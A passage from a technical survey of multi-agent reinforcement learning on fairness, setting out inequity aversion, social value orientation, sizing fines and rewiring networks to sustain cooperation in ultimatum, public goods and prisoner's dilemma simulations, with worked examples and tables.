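In the first game, the proposer's own β keeps it offering an even split. In the other two games, only the threat of rejection protects the last agent, and the other agents learn to leave it almost exactly the minimum it will accept. In one three-agent run, the last agent rejected a division five times as the first two tested how little it would accept.

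De Jong and colleagues ran longer versions 1,000 times each with slightly different settings. The last agent received an average of 27.7 with two agents and 18 with three. With ten agents it received 6.7, well above the minimum of 4.0, so larger groups pushed it less close to its minimum. Groups of 100 kept to an acceptable division in only 81% of runs until the experimenters made learning ten times slower.

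Under the formula, the first of three agents could keep 68 and leave 15.8 for each of the others, but in the long runs the first two averaged 41 each. These two raise their demands at the same time until the third is about to reject, and after that the first can gain only if the second gives something up. The relatively even split between them comes from how they learn as well as from the fairness function.

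The results also depend on whether every agent accepts the starting division. Other accepted divisions led to much the same results, but when an agent rejected the starting division, the ordinary automata stayed stuck, and those with the driving force all learned to demand nothing. The experiments therefore show agents moving from one acceptable division to another, but not recovering from a breakdown.

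Rejection in these games is also much less targeted than a fine, because it is a veto and every agent loses its reward, including those that demanded little. If a third agent rejects 15 out of 100, it gives up 15 and the other two lose 85 between them, even if only one of them was greedy. These results show that an agent with a veto can secure a minimum share, but not whether a fine aimed at one agent can do the same.

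People do seem to offer more when every responder has a veto. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, asked 400 online workers what they would offer and the minimum they would accept in a group ultimatum game, in which the responders share any accepted offer equally. In groups of ten, the average offer to the nine responders was 26.5% of the total when only one had to accept and 35.4% when all nine did. In groups of five, it rose from 27.9% to 32.8%.

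The minimums allow a rough check on the formula. When everyone had to accept, responders wanted a combined share of at least 21.8% in groups of five and 23.4% in groups of ten. Inequity aversion with α = 0.3 implies 21.8% and 22.5%. So the formula gets the effect of group size about right, but with half the α of the simulated agents. This is weak evidence for the theory, since people who asked for about a fifth regardless of group size would have given similar answers.

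### Comparing rewards over time

In the games so far, everyone receives their reward at the same time. In a sequential social dilemma, agents act over many steps in a simulated world, so one agent may pick an apple now and another ten steps later. Comparing rewards at any single step would make whoever picked most recently look privileged.

Hughes, Leibo, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solved this by comparing running totals of reward that fade over time. At each step, an agent's old total shrinks by a fixed percentage and its new reward is added. Every agent can see everyone else's total. The inequity terms reduce an agent's reward during training, and the agent learns which actions make that reduction smaller. This version has no u⁰ and does not classify agents as exploited or not.

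The experiments used groups of five agents in two games that later researchers widely used. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another's by 50.

The two parts of the formula, which Hughes and colleagues call guilt (β, the dislike of being ahead) and envy (α, the dislike of being behind), helped in different games. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents took on most of the cleaning. Removing waste is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its lead, because it creates apples for the others. Envy did not help there, since fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, where cooperation means holding back, one envious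 agent in five was enough to stop overharvesting, because it fined offenders at the right moment. But the fines destroyed a large part of what the group had gained.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, so guilt works only when almost the whole group is guilty. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, weights they chose by trial and error. By the share formula, an agent with α = 5 in a group of five would reject anything under 86% of an equal split, making it far stricter than the people in the ultimatum experiments.

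Totals of past rewards can also mislead when luck plays a large part. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) instead compare the rewards agents receive in the rest of the episode, and combine a concern for equality with a direct concern for others' rewards. In Cleanup and Harvest, their agents collected more in total and shared it more equally than inequity-averse agents did. The method suits training, when the rest of the episode is on record, but an agent deciding during play whether to fine another would have to predict those rewards.

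### Social value orientation

Inequity aversion always treats an equal outcome as the ideal. Psychologists use a broader measure, social value orientation, to describe how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists selfish, competitive, prosocial and altruistic types.

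McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the preference as an angle. They divide the average reward of the others by the agent's own reward and take the arctangent. If the agent has everything, the angle is 0°. If it has the same as the others' average, the angle is 45°, and if the others have everything, it is 90°. Each agent has a target angle, and its utility is

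own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

where w sets how much the target matters. With a target of 45°, an agent that earns 7.5 while the others average 2.5 is at about 18° and loses 27w. It would lose the same at 75 and 25, because the angle depends only on the ratio. In the inequity-aversion formula, the loss would be ten times as large.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. The equality score is 1 when everyone earns the same positive amount.

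| Target angles | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that all aimed for equality earned almost nothing in Cleanup. When all the agents preferred others to have the reward, they produced plenty, but a few got nearly all of it by specialising in eating the apples the rest produced. The mixed populations had more equal outcomes in both games and the highest total reward in Cleanup. A designer therefore cannot assume that agents that share a standard of fairness will reach an equal outcome.

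### When the agents are not alike

All these measures treat a difference in reward as a sign that somebody has behaved well or badly. This makes sense if the agents are identical, but otherwise one may earn less than another while behaving in the same way. People adjust for this to some extent. De Jong and colleagues describe ultimatum experiments in which players offered less to wealthier opponents and accepted less from poorer ones.

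Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show how the comparison goes wrong in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by defecting, whatever the other does. In this version, the second prisoner always serves five extra years because of a previous conviction. Each prisoner's reward is the negative of the number of years served.

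| First and second prisoner | Rewards | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1 and −6 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Cooperate, defect | −3 and −5 | 0 and 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0 and −8 | 1 and 0 |
| Defect, defect | −2 and −7 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

In the second row, the second prisoner exploits the first but still serves two years longer, so comparing raw rewards makes the exploiter look like the victim.

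The fairness term also changes each prisoner's incentive to defect. Without it, defecting saves each of them one year. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the first prisoner gains only 0.1 in utility by defecting, because it dislikes being so far ahead. The second gains 2.8 because defecting narrows the gap, so a term meant to encourage cooperation nearly triples that prisoner's incentive to defect.

The first remedy is to rescale each reward to the agent's own range before comparing it with other agents' rewards. Demir and colleagues subtract the agent's lowest reward and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest. For the first prisoner, a reward of −1 in a range from −3 to 0 becomes 2/3. As the last column of the table shows, mutual cooperation now looks equal, and the exploiter in the second row comes out ahead.

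Only the fairness terms use the rescaled numbers, and the prisoners still serve their real sentences. With the same α and β as before, each prisoner now gains 0.7 by defecting against a cooperator. That is better than a gain of 1, but β would have to exceed 1 to remove the temptation to defect, because defecting still saves a whole year and a rescaled lead can't exceed 1. Weights that suit raw rewards therefore need retuning.

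In longer games, nobody knows the full range of possible totals in advance, so each agent uses the highest and lowest running totals it has had so far. This could mislead an agent that others have always exploited, because it has never had a good result and so a mediocre one falls near the top of its range.

The second change gives each agent its own multiplier for α and β, so that an agent with more influence on the game can give fairness more weight. Designers set the multipliers by hand. For Harvest, the preprint of *Fairness over Equality* (2026) lists multipliers of 4 for ordinary and low-reward agents, and 6 for agents that earn more per apple or have a wider beam. Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn the multipliers in future.

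With the third change, an agent no longer needs to see everyone's rewards. It receives the current rescaled total of each agent it can see. For each agent out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. Information about how well others are doing therefore spreads between neighbours with some delay.

Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together in two games. In Coins, two agents each have a colour, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour hurts that agent. One agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Agents without a fairness term took every coin they could and earned about zero on average. Standard inequity aversion produced some cooperation, and the revised version led both agents to collect only coins of their own colour.

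In Harvest, five of the ten agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Agents could use a beam to remove each other from the game for 25 steps, instead of fining each other. Under standard inequity aversion, the low earners were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under standard social value orientation, both groups fired equally often, but high earners spent more time out of the game because low earners had learned to target them to reduce the gap. This pattern disappeared in the revised version. When the agents instead had beams of different widths, standard inequity aversion improved results overall but widened the gap between the two groups, and the revised version closed it.

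These results are strong evidence against comparing raw rewards, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy. The revised agents had all three changes at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Agents in Coins can see the whole board, so sharing local information was tested only in Harvest.

Rescaling also takes each agent's range as given. An agent that earns three times as much per apple as its neighbour counts as equal to it if both are equally close to their own best. That seems right if the difference reflects ability or need, but wrong if it comes from an unfair rule that the agents ought to resist. Among the twenty companies that share a server, one that pays for less processor time should perhaps expect less, while one that gets less because of a configuration error has a legitimate complaint, but their rescaled rewards look the same.

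Each agent here calculates its own rescaled total and passes it on, so false reports are a problem in an open system, as they are for Zimmer and colleagues' agents.

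## Setting the size and probability of a fine

An agent that has detected unfair treatment must also choose how large a fine to impose, and how often. In the all-or-nothing game, a fine of e = 3 imposed with certainty makes full contribution the better choice. The same fine can fail when agents may contribute any amount from 0 to 10 and learn in small steps.

For the public goods game, de Jong and Tuyls replace the inequity-aversion formula with a simpler utility. Agents play in pairs, and an agent's utility is its reward minus its partner's. Both agents receive the same share of the pool, so the difference in their rewards equals the gap in their contributions. If one agent gives 5 and the other gives 3, their rewards are 1 and 3, so the first agent's utility is −2. An agent is willing to punish when its utility is negative, that is, when its partner gave less.

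This differs slightly from the rule in their template, where an agent imposes a fine if doing so raises its own utility. With c = 1 and e = 3, any fine raises the punisher's utility by 2, even a fine on a more generous partner, so an agent that followed the template literally would fine everyone.

### Why a certain fine can lower contributions

Suppose a learner gives 2, and its partner gives 8 and always fines anyone who gives less. If the learner tries giving 3, it still gets the same fine, and the extra unit lowers its reward by 1 − r/2, which is 0.25 when r = 1.5. The learner therefore drifts back to 2 and then towards 0. The third column of this table shows its reward when the fine is certain.

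| Learner's contribution | Reward without fines | With a certain fine of 3 | With a fine of 3 at probability gap/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 2.50 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 3.90 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Giving 8 is still the learner's best choice under the certain fine, but a learner that starts at 2 and only tries nearby amounts will not discover this.

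De Jong and Tuyls's remedy is to punish at random, with a probability equal to the gap in contributions divided by C. Each extra unit still costs the learner 0.25, but it now lowers the probability of a fine by 0.1, which saves 0.30 on average. The learner gains 0.05 per unit all the way up to 8, as the last column shows. For this to work, e/C must be greater than 1 − r/2, or equivalently

e > (1 − r/2) × C

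With these settings e must be more than 2.5, so a fine of 3 passes narrowly.

De Jong and Tuyls also give a more general condition, that the probability of punishment must exceed (1 − r/2) × gap / e. This ensures that matching the partner earns more than staying put, but not that a small step does. A partner that always punishes satisfies the condition at every gap, since the right-hand side never exceeds 0.83, but its fines still push the learner down. A small-step learner needs the probability to rise by more than 0.083 for each unit of gap. A straight line through zero with such a slope meets both requirements.

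A fine below 2.5 can still work when the gap is small. With e = 2, the partner could punish with probability gap/6, so each unit by which the learner closes the gap lowers its expected fine by 0.33. But punishment becomes certain at a gap of 6, so a learner with a larger gap again has no reason to take the first step.

### What the learner has to receive

The calculation uses average fines, but in any one game the learner pays either 3 or nothing. The gain of 0.05 from contributing one more unit is very small compared with that variation. If the fines at contributions of 2 and 3 are independent, a learner would need roughly 7,000 comparisons before the difference in its average rewards was twice the standard error.

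The cap on the learning rule may cause a worse problem. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2008), the cap is meant to preserve the direction of each adjustment while limiting its size. With random fines it can reverse the average direction. Take a learner with a mean of 2 and a spread σ of 1 that tries 3 against a partner giving 8:

- Half the time, it pays a fine for both contributions or for neither, and 3 scores 0.25 worse.
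- In 30% of cases, it pays only for the 2. The 3 scores 2.75 better, which the cap reduces to 1.
- In 20% of cases, it pays only for the 3. The 3 scores 3.25 worse, which the cap also reduces to 1.

On average, 3 now scores 0.025 worse than 2, instead of 0.05 better. The cap reduces the fines but not the cost of contributing, and its effect grows as the curve narrows. A designer can avoid this by always charging the average fine, 0.3 per unit of gap. The incentive is the same, and the learner receives a smooth signal.

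The required fine also depends on whether agents learn from reward or from utility. De Jong and Tuyls write in a footnote that agents learn from their utility, but elsewhere they describe learning from individual reward alone. The derivation works only for reward. Contributing an extra unit lowers the learner's reward by 0.25 and raises its partner's by 0.75, which reduces the learner's utility by 1, far more than the 0.30 it saves in fines. The fine would have to exceed 10 to offset that loss. Agents built this way should use utility to decide whom to punish and reward to decide how much to contribute.

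*Learning to Cooperate in a Continuous Tragedy of the Commons* (De Jong and Tuyls, 2009) sets the cost of punishing at c = 1 and the fine at 3, but neither of the conditions above includes c. This cost doesn't affect the lower contributor's choice, but the higher contributor punishes more often the more it gives. If it actually pays c each time, every extra unit it gives costs it 0.10 on top of the usual 0.25.

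### A mixed population

So far the partner has contributed a fixed 8. If it also learns, it can gain 0.25 for each unit it cuts, because nobody fines the higher contributor. The lower contributor gains only 0.05 for each unit it adds. If both adjust their contributions in proportion to these gains, they meet at about 3, or at 2.75 if c is deducted from the punisher's payoff.

Once both agents contribute the same amount, neither gains by changing its contribution alone. Giving one unit more costs 0.25, and giving one unit less saves 0.25 but adds 0.30 in expected fines. This is true at every common level, including zero, so the rule rewards equal contributions rather than high ones. The agents may not stay at a common level while they explore. If the partner's trial contributions fall above and below that level equally often, each extra unit saves the learner only 0.15 in expected fines, less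 than the 0.25 it costs, so both agents' contributions drift down.

In a larger population, let q be the share of an agent's partners that give more than it does. Contributing an extra unit saves the agent 0.30 × q on average and costs it 0.25, so it is worthwhile only if q is more than 5/6. If the agent also has to pay for punishing those who give less, q must be more than 7/8.

De Jong and Tuyls start a third of their agents at zero and a third at around 7, while the remaining third always give 10. They also test populations without the fixed contributors. The starting incentives below assume that agents meet at random and that c is not charged.

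| Population | Learner's contribution | Partners giving more | Effect of one extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fixed contributors | 0 | 67% | −0.05 |
| With fixed contributors | 7 | 50% | −0.10 |
| Without | 0 | 50% | −0.10 |
| Without | 7 | 25% | −0.175 |

Every learner should therefore reduce its contribution or stay at zero. But in the simulations, populations without fixed contributors settled at contributions of about 7, the most cooperative strategy present, and learners contributed even more when the population included fixed contributors.

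The inequality explains why a low contributor raises its contribution towards that of a steady, more generous partner, but not why a whole population converges to the level of its highest contributors. In the ultimatum game, the same type of learner behaves more as the arithmetic would suggest. De Jong and colleagues found that populations without fixed examples ended up offering about 0.01 out of 10, which they attribute to learners pulling each other's strategies down.

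Something else in the public goods simulations must be raising contributions. If only the lower contributor in each pair updated its strategy, contributions could only rise, which would be enough to explain the increase, but de Jong and Tuyls describe no such restriction. The network may also help, because 5/6 refers to an agent's games and not to the population. For example, an agent whose only neighbour always gives 10 meets a higher contributor in every game.

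A designer who does not want to rely on such effects can raise the fine. If a share f of the population always gives the full amount, every learner gains by contributing more when e exceeds (1 − r/2) × C / f. The fine must therefore be more than 7.5 if a third of the agents always give the full amount, and more than 25 if a tenth do. Charging c raises both figures.

### More than two players

In a larger group, several agents can fine the same defector, so each fine can be smaller. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) works out the condition for agents that contribute either everything or nothing. If all n − 1 others fine a defector by e, contributing pays better when the fines add up to more than the temptation to defect:

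(n − 1) × e > C × (1 − r/n)

For two players, this is the same as the earlier condition. With five players, r = 3 and an endowment of 1, a player gains 0.4 by defecting, so each of the four others must fine the defector more than 0.1.

A fixed fine works here even though the agents learn in small steps. They adjust their probability of contributing rather than the amount, so each small increase in that probability lowers their expected fines. Fixed fines cause problems only when learners move through intermediate amounts that are all fined the same.

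The result also depends on everyone joining in. Here are the fines needed when r = 3 and the endowment is 1.

| Players | Gain from defecting | Fine per punisher if all others punish | Fine per punisher if only two punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.045 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.010 | 0.49 |

If everyone punishes, the fine each agent must impose becomes very small in a large group, but if the number of punishers stays fixed as the group grows, the fine must rise because a contributor gets back less of what it puts in. If twenty companies sharing a server set their fines at 0.045, the system would fail as soon as one company stopped punishing.

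The cost of punishing cancels out in this derivation because it is the same whether or not the agent contributes. It does not cancel out when fines depend on the gap between contributions. In *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, an agent that contributes less than the common level is punished by all the others, and one that contributes more punishes all the others. An agent that goes above the common level therefore pays for both the extra contribution and the punishing.

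### Errors in observing contributions

All these conditions assume that punishers know what everyone gave. In the all-or-nothing game, suppose punishers miss a fraction m of defections and wrongly fine a fraction w of contributions. Contributing then reduces an agent's expected fines by only (1 − m − w) times their full amount, so the fines have to be 1/(1 − m − w) times as large. For two agents with e = 3 and a temptation of 2.5, an agent does better by contributing only if the two error rates add up to less than 1/6, so error rates of 1/10 each are too high.

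In the five-player example, those error rates raise the necessary fine from 0.1 to 0.125 per punisher. Even if everyone always contributes, each agent then loses 0.05 per round to undeserved fines, and imposing them also reduces the punishers' payoffs.

When contributions can take any value, measurement errors have little effect on an agent that is far behind. Suppose the partner gives 8 and reads every contribution as 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. For a learner that gives 2, the errors cancel out on average, and each extra unit still reduces its expected fine by 0.30. But a learner that gives more than 6 appears to give more than its partner half the time, so an extra unit saves only 0.15, which is less than the learner loses by giving it. The learner therefore stops at 6, where it earns 3.90. Matching its partner would earn it only 3.70, because it would still pay an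 average of 0.30 in undeserved fines. Those fines would average 1.50 if any apparent shortfall drew the full fine of 3, so proportional punishment is also much gentler on agents that have done nothing wrong.

Errors that are always in the same direction do more damage. If each of two agents reads the other's contribution as 2 too high, each can give 2 less than the other without being fined, and they undercut each other until both give nothing. If both readings are 2 too low, each must give 2 more than the other to avoid a fine, and contributions climb to the maximum.

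Accidents in carrying out a contribution are easier to deal with. If a tenth of contributions come out at a random amount, the agent's choice affects only the other nine-tenths. The cost of contributing and the saving in fines both fall by a tenth, so the threshold for e stays the same. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* examined how people punish in this situation, in games with automated players. People's choice of punishment depended partly on whether earlier punishment had changed the target's contributions. An agent could similarly stop fining a partner that never responds.

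Some fines fall on the wrong agents for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, studied people who based punishment on factors other than low contributions, and found that this weakened cooperation. The formula gives one reason to expect this result. A fine imposed regardless of how much an agent contributes adds equally to both sides of the comparison, so it lowers the agent's reward without giving it any incentive to contribute.

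### Fixed and proportional fines compared

People seem to punish larger shortfalls more heavily. *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment* applies a model with this property to three public goods experiments, and proposes that the propensity to punish has settled at the level where an agent's marginal expected gain is zero. In the two-agent game, that would mean an expected fine of exactly 0.25 per unit of shortfall. Such a fine would leave learners indifferent between giving more and giving less, so the expected fine should be somewhat higher than the model implies.

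Simulations do not consistently favour proportional punishment. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013), players contribute any amount and punish those who fall below a personal threshold. Strict punishment increased cooperation more than graduated punishment did in a spatially structured population. However, the players do not learn. Low scorers are more likely to die and be replaced by the offspring of other players. A fixed fine can trap an agent that learns in small steps, because contributing slightly more does not reduce the fine until the agent reaches the threshold. This is less of an obstacle in the simulation, where a newcomer can inherit a much higher contribution than its predecessor made. The result is therefore weak evidence against proportional fines for learning agents, but it suggests that a designer can use a fixed fine when agents copy successful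 strategies.

*The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* uses a rule closer to de Jong and Tuyls's, since the probability of punishment grows with the difference in rewards. It reports better results than earlier forms of both peer and pool punishment. That is encouraging, but in pool punishment agents pay into a common fund in advance, which is a different decision from paying for each fine.

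A straight-line rule suits the public goods game because every unit withheld is worth the same 0.25. In other dilemmas, each extra unit taken may bring more profit than the last, and expected fines then have to rise more steeply too. *Preventing the tragedy of the commons through punishment of over-consumers* (2012) models users of a shared resource and concludes that some punishment is necessary even when those who take little are rewarded, and that it has to increase non-linearly with over-consumption.

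A very large fine is not always a safe choice either. In *Punish, but not too hard* (2010), players occupy a spatial network, and some of them defect while punishing other defectors. With the payoff that punishers give up held constant, ordinary defectors survived under a small fine, but cooperators and punishing defectors displaced them under a moderate one. When the fine was too large, the punishing defectors became too few to have any effect, and the population returned to the state it would have reached without punishment. The formulas above have no such upper limit because they assume that punishers are always available.

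## Refusing to deal with exploiters

A fine leaves the two agents paired, so the exploiter can try again in the next game. De Jong and Tuyls therefore combine fines with rewiring, which lets an agent replace a neighbour that exploits it.

### The rewiring rule

An agent considers rewiring only when it contributed more than its partner. It cuts the link with a probability equal to the gap in their contributions divided by C, the same formula as for a fine. If C is 10 and one agent gives 8 while its neighbour gives 2, the more generous agent cuts the link 60% of the time.

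The agent then links to a random neighbour of the exploiter. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts proposed this way of choosing a replacement in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006). They reasoned that people tend to meet the acquaintances of those they already know, and that exploiters also seek out cooperators, so an exploiter's neighbours are likely to be good partners. In their model a defector can leave another defector, but in de Jong and Tuyls's version agents that give equally little never break their link, so an exploiter's neighbours may be no better than the exploiter.

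An agent may not cut a link if this would leave either agent with no links. Santos and colleagues use this restriction to keep the network connected. It also helps when agents learn, because an agent without neighbours would play no games and could never learn to behave better.

De Jong and Tuyls decided against letting agents pick the best partners they can find, because exploiters would use the same freedom to find generous agents. In the two-player game with r = 1.5, an agent gains 0.75 from each unit its partner contributes, whether or not it contributes anything itself, so exploiters and cooperators want the same partners. Preliminary experiments suggested that free choice could seriously impair cooperation. In their ultimatum study, de Jong and colleagues add that the danger is greatest when agents also share information about reputations, because exploiters can then identify their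 targets quickly.

The rule never shuts an exploiter out completely. At each step, the simulation picks an agent at random and has it play a random neighbour, so even an agent with one link plays whenever it is picked. In a population of n agents, an agent plays two games per n steps on average, one that it starts and one that a neighbour starts. An agent whose only link is to an agent with 30 neighbours still plays 1.03 games on average. Losing almost all its links therefore roughly halves the number of games an exploiter plays, but does not reduce what it earns in each one.

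### The public goods experiment

De Jong and Tuyls tested fines and rewiring together on a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. Populations of 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents played the two-player public goods game with C = 10, r = 1.5 and e = 3. As before, a third of each population were fixed-strategy agents, which always contribute 10 and punish those who give less. Another third were learners that start at zero, which de Jong and Tuyls call individually rational, and the final third were learners that start near 7. The fixed-strategy agents were included because nobody would punish if nobody contributed. De Jong and Tuyls repeated each setting 50 times, and each run lasted 6,000 games per agent.

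| Result | Without rewiring | With rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Games per agent before contributions settled | about 5,500 | about 5,000 |
| Average contribution | about 9 | closer to 10 |
| Neighbours with similar contributions | about 75% | nearly 100% |

Population size made little difference. If the average includes the fixed third, as it did in the ultimatum study, the learners in the unchanging network gave about 8.5 on average. The last row measures agreement rather than generosity, since a population that contributed nothing would also score 100%.

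Agents rewired only about 1,000 times, after fewer than 1% of games. The network in the ultimatum study had about two links per agent. A population of 50 built that way has about 100 links, so 1,000 changes would replace each link ten times on average. That makes the large effect of rewiring less surprising than de Jong and Tuyls found it. The changes also made the largest hubs larger. In populations of 50, one agent ended up with more than 30 neighbours.

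De Jong and Tuyls then varied the share of fixed-strategy agents from 0 to 100%, and reported results for 100 agents. With no fixed agents, the population settled at about 7. Without rewiring, the learners stayed at about 7 until roughly 40% of the population was fixed at 10. Agreement fell at first as the share rose, because each fixed agent added to the number of mismatched pairs. With rewiring, a small share of fixed agents was enough to bring the whole population to full contribution. When 10% of agents were fixed, one agent had links to 63 of the 100. If that hub is a fixed contributor, many learners can learn the desired behaviour directly from it.

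These figures do not quite match the earlier ones. If a third of the agents give 10 and the rest give 7, the average is 8, not 9. Either the learners had begun to rise above 7 by then, or the averages are rough.

De Jong and Tuyls attribute the effect of rewiring to cooperators becoming densely linked to each other while defectors keep only a link or two. A defector's few remaining games are then mostly against cooperators, who punish it. But the rule could also produce the opposite result, because low contributors neither leave nor punish each other and could end up in a group of their own. The cooperators' new links may prevent this. A fixed contributor that leaves an exploiter links to one of that exploiter's neighbours, and if the neighbour also gives little, the contributor punishes that neighbour next.

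The ultimatum study used the same rewiring method, with rejection in place of fines. Its fixed agents always offered 4.5 out of 10 and rejected anything lower. Half the learners started near 4.5 and half near zero. These are the results for 200 agents.

| Share of fixed agents | Average offer without rewiring | Average offer with rewiring | Accepted offers without rewiring | Accepted offers with rewiring |
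|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 63% | 62% |
| 30% | 2.64 | 4.45 | 57% | 87% |
| 50% | 4.17 | 4.47 | 70% | 91% |
| 80% | 4.47 | 4.49 | 88% | 97% |

Rewiring greatly increased the influence of the fixed agents but made no difference without them. It seems to spread a standard that some agents already hold, so a designer who relies on it has to include agents that hold the right one.

### How selfish were the selfish agents?

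The learners that start at zero are the experiment's closest match to outside agents that care only about their own reward. But they are selfish only in how they begin and how they learn. They follow the same rules for punishing and rewiring as every other agent, and they adjust their contributions when doing so increases their reward. De Jong and Tuyls did not test agents that never punish or never learn.

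Agents that never punish could undermine the result even if they contribute generously. With e = 3, a learner that gives more saves only slightly more in fines than the extra giving costs it, and the saving falls below that cost once more than a sixth of its more generous partners stop punishing. A larger fine would leave room for more partners who don't punish.

An agent that never learns would keep contributing nothing however often the others fined it. Against a partner that gives 10, it would earn 4.5 per game after the fine, while the partner would lose 2.5 plus any cost of punishing. A full contributor would cut the link after the first game, so rewiring should protect most of the population. But the restriction on last links means that some agent must always remain the exploiter's neighbour.

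The experiment therefore shows that agents learning from their own reward can become cooperative when nearly everyone around them, including the other learners, enforces the norm. It does not show that a population can withstand outsiders that refuse to enforce the norm or do not respond to fines.

### Exclusion when agents imitate each other

De Jong and Tuyls used rewiring only together with punishment. They argue that exclusion alone works when agents copy successful neighbours, but not when each agent learns from its own reward.

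Santos and colleagues showed that refusing to deal with exploiters works when agents learn by imitation. In their simulations, which had no fines, 1,000 agents played the prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours, and half of them started as cooperators. In the hardest version, mutual cooperation gave each player 1, mutual defection gave each 0, and a defector got 2 from a cooperator, who lost 1.

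At each step, an agent reconsidered either its strategy or one of its links. To reconsider its strategy, it compared its total payoff with a random neighbour's, and the higher the neighbour's total, the more likely it was to copy that neighbour. With an average of 30 links per agent, defectors took over when the links never changed, but cooperators eliminated them when agents reconsidered links more than about four times as often as strategies. Agents with more links had to rewire faster to get the same result, since they had more bad links to replace.

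Exclusion works because agents compare total payoffs when deciding whom to imitate. A defector with 30 cooperating neighbours earns 60, while a cooperator with 30 cooperating neighbours earns 30. If 20 neighbours abandon the defector, its total falls to 20, and the cooperator becomes the more attractive one to copy. Payoffs had a weak influence in these simulations, where an agent copied a neighbour that was 30 ahead only about 54% of the time. When Santos and colleagues strengthened this influence, agents had to rewire faster for cooperation to win.

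The learners in de Jong and Tuyls's model never make this comparison, because they score two possible contributions in a single game with the same partner. Without fines, the lower contribution earns 0.25 more for each unit withheld, whoever the partner is and however many others have left. An exploiter that has lost all but one neighbour still gets a signal to give less. For this type of learner, then, no experiment is needed to show that the argument is correct.

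Refusing to play can also deprive agents of games they need to learn from. In the ultimatum study, de Jong and colleagues let agents decline to play with partners they considered less cooperative than themselves, although the program forced a tenth of the games to go ahead. The agents played only about half their games and made deals in more than 80% of those. However, they had great difficulty settling on a common strategy, because they avoided the partners they would have had to adapt to.

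### Learners that look beyond one game

The argument does not apply to every agent that learns from its own reward, because an agent whose reward covers several games can learn that defecting now will lose it good partners later.

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained selfish agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. In every round, each agent saw what all the others had done in their last game and chose one of them as a partner for a prisoner's dilemma. The chosen agent could not refuse. Each player received a reward of 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator received nothing.

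This is the all-or-nothing public goods game with r = 1.5 in different units. Multiplying that game's rewards by 0.4 and adding 1 gives exactly these numbers. The result is therefore directly relevant to de Jong and Tuyls's claim, and it differs from what they expected:

1. The agents first learned to defect, since they did not yet know how to choose partners.
2. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had learned to choose cooperators and exploit them.
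3. From about 5,000 episodes, more of them learned to defect against partners that had defected in their last game, and exploitation fell.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

With random partners, the agents learned to defect and never recovered. In the second stage, free choice of partners helped exploiters, as de Jong and Tuyls feared, but here that stage was temporary. The agents did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes if they experimented too little, and they cooperated less if they experimented too much.

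Agents sanctioned defectors through retaliation as well as exclusion. Most ended up playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last action. Defecting against a defector immediately earns 1 instead of nothing, but other agents see the defection and become less likely to choose the retaliator next. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and for a time earned the most. Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that cooperation still needed enough agents willing to retaliate.

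*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) isolates exclusion more cleanly, because its agents cannot retaliate against anyone in particular. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it uses with every partner. After several rounds, it adjusts that probability according to its rewards. Under one rule, an agent keeps its partner only if both cooperated, and otherwise gets a new one at random.

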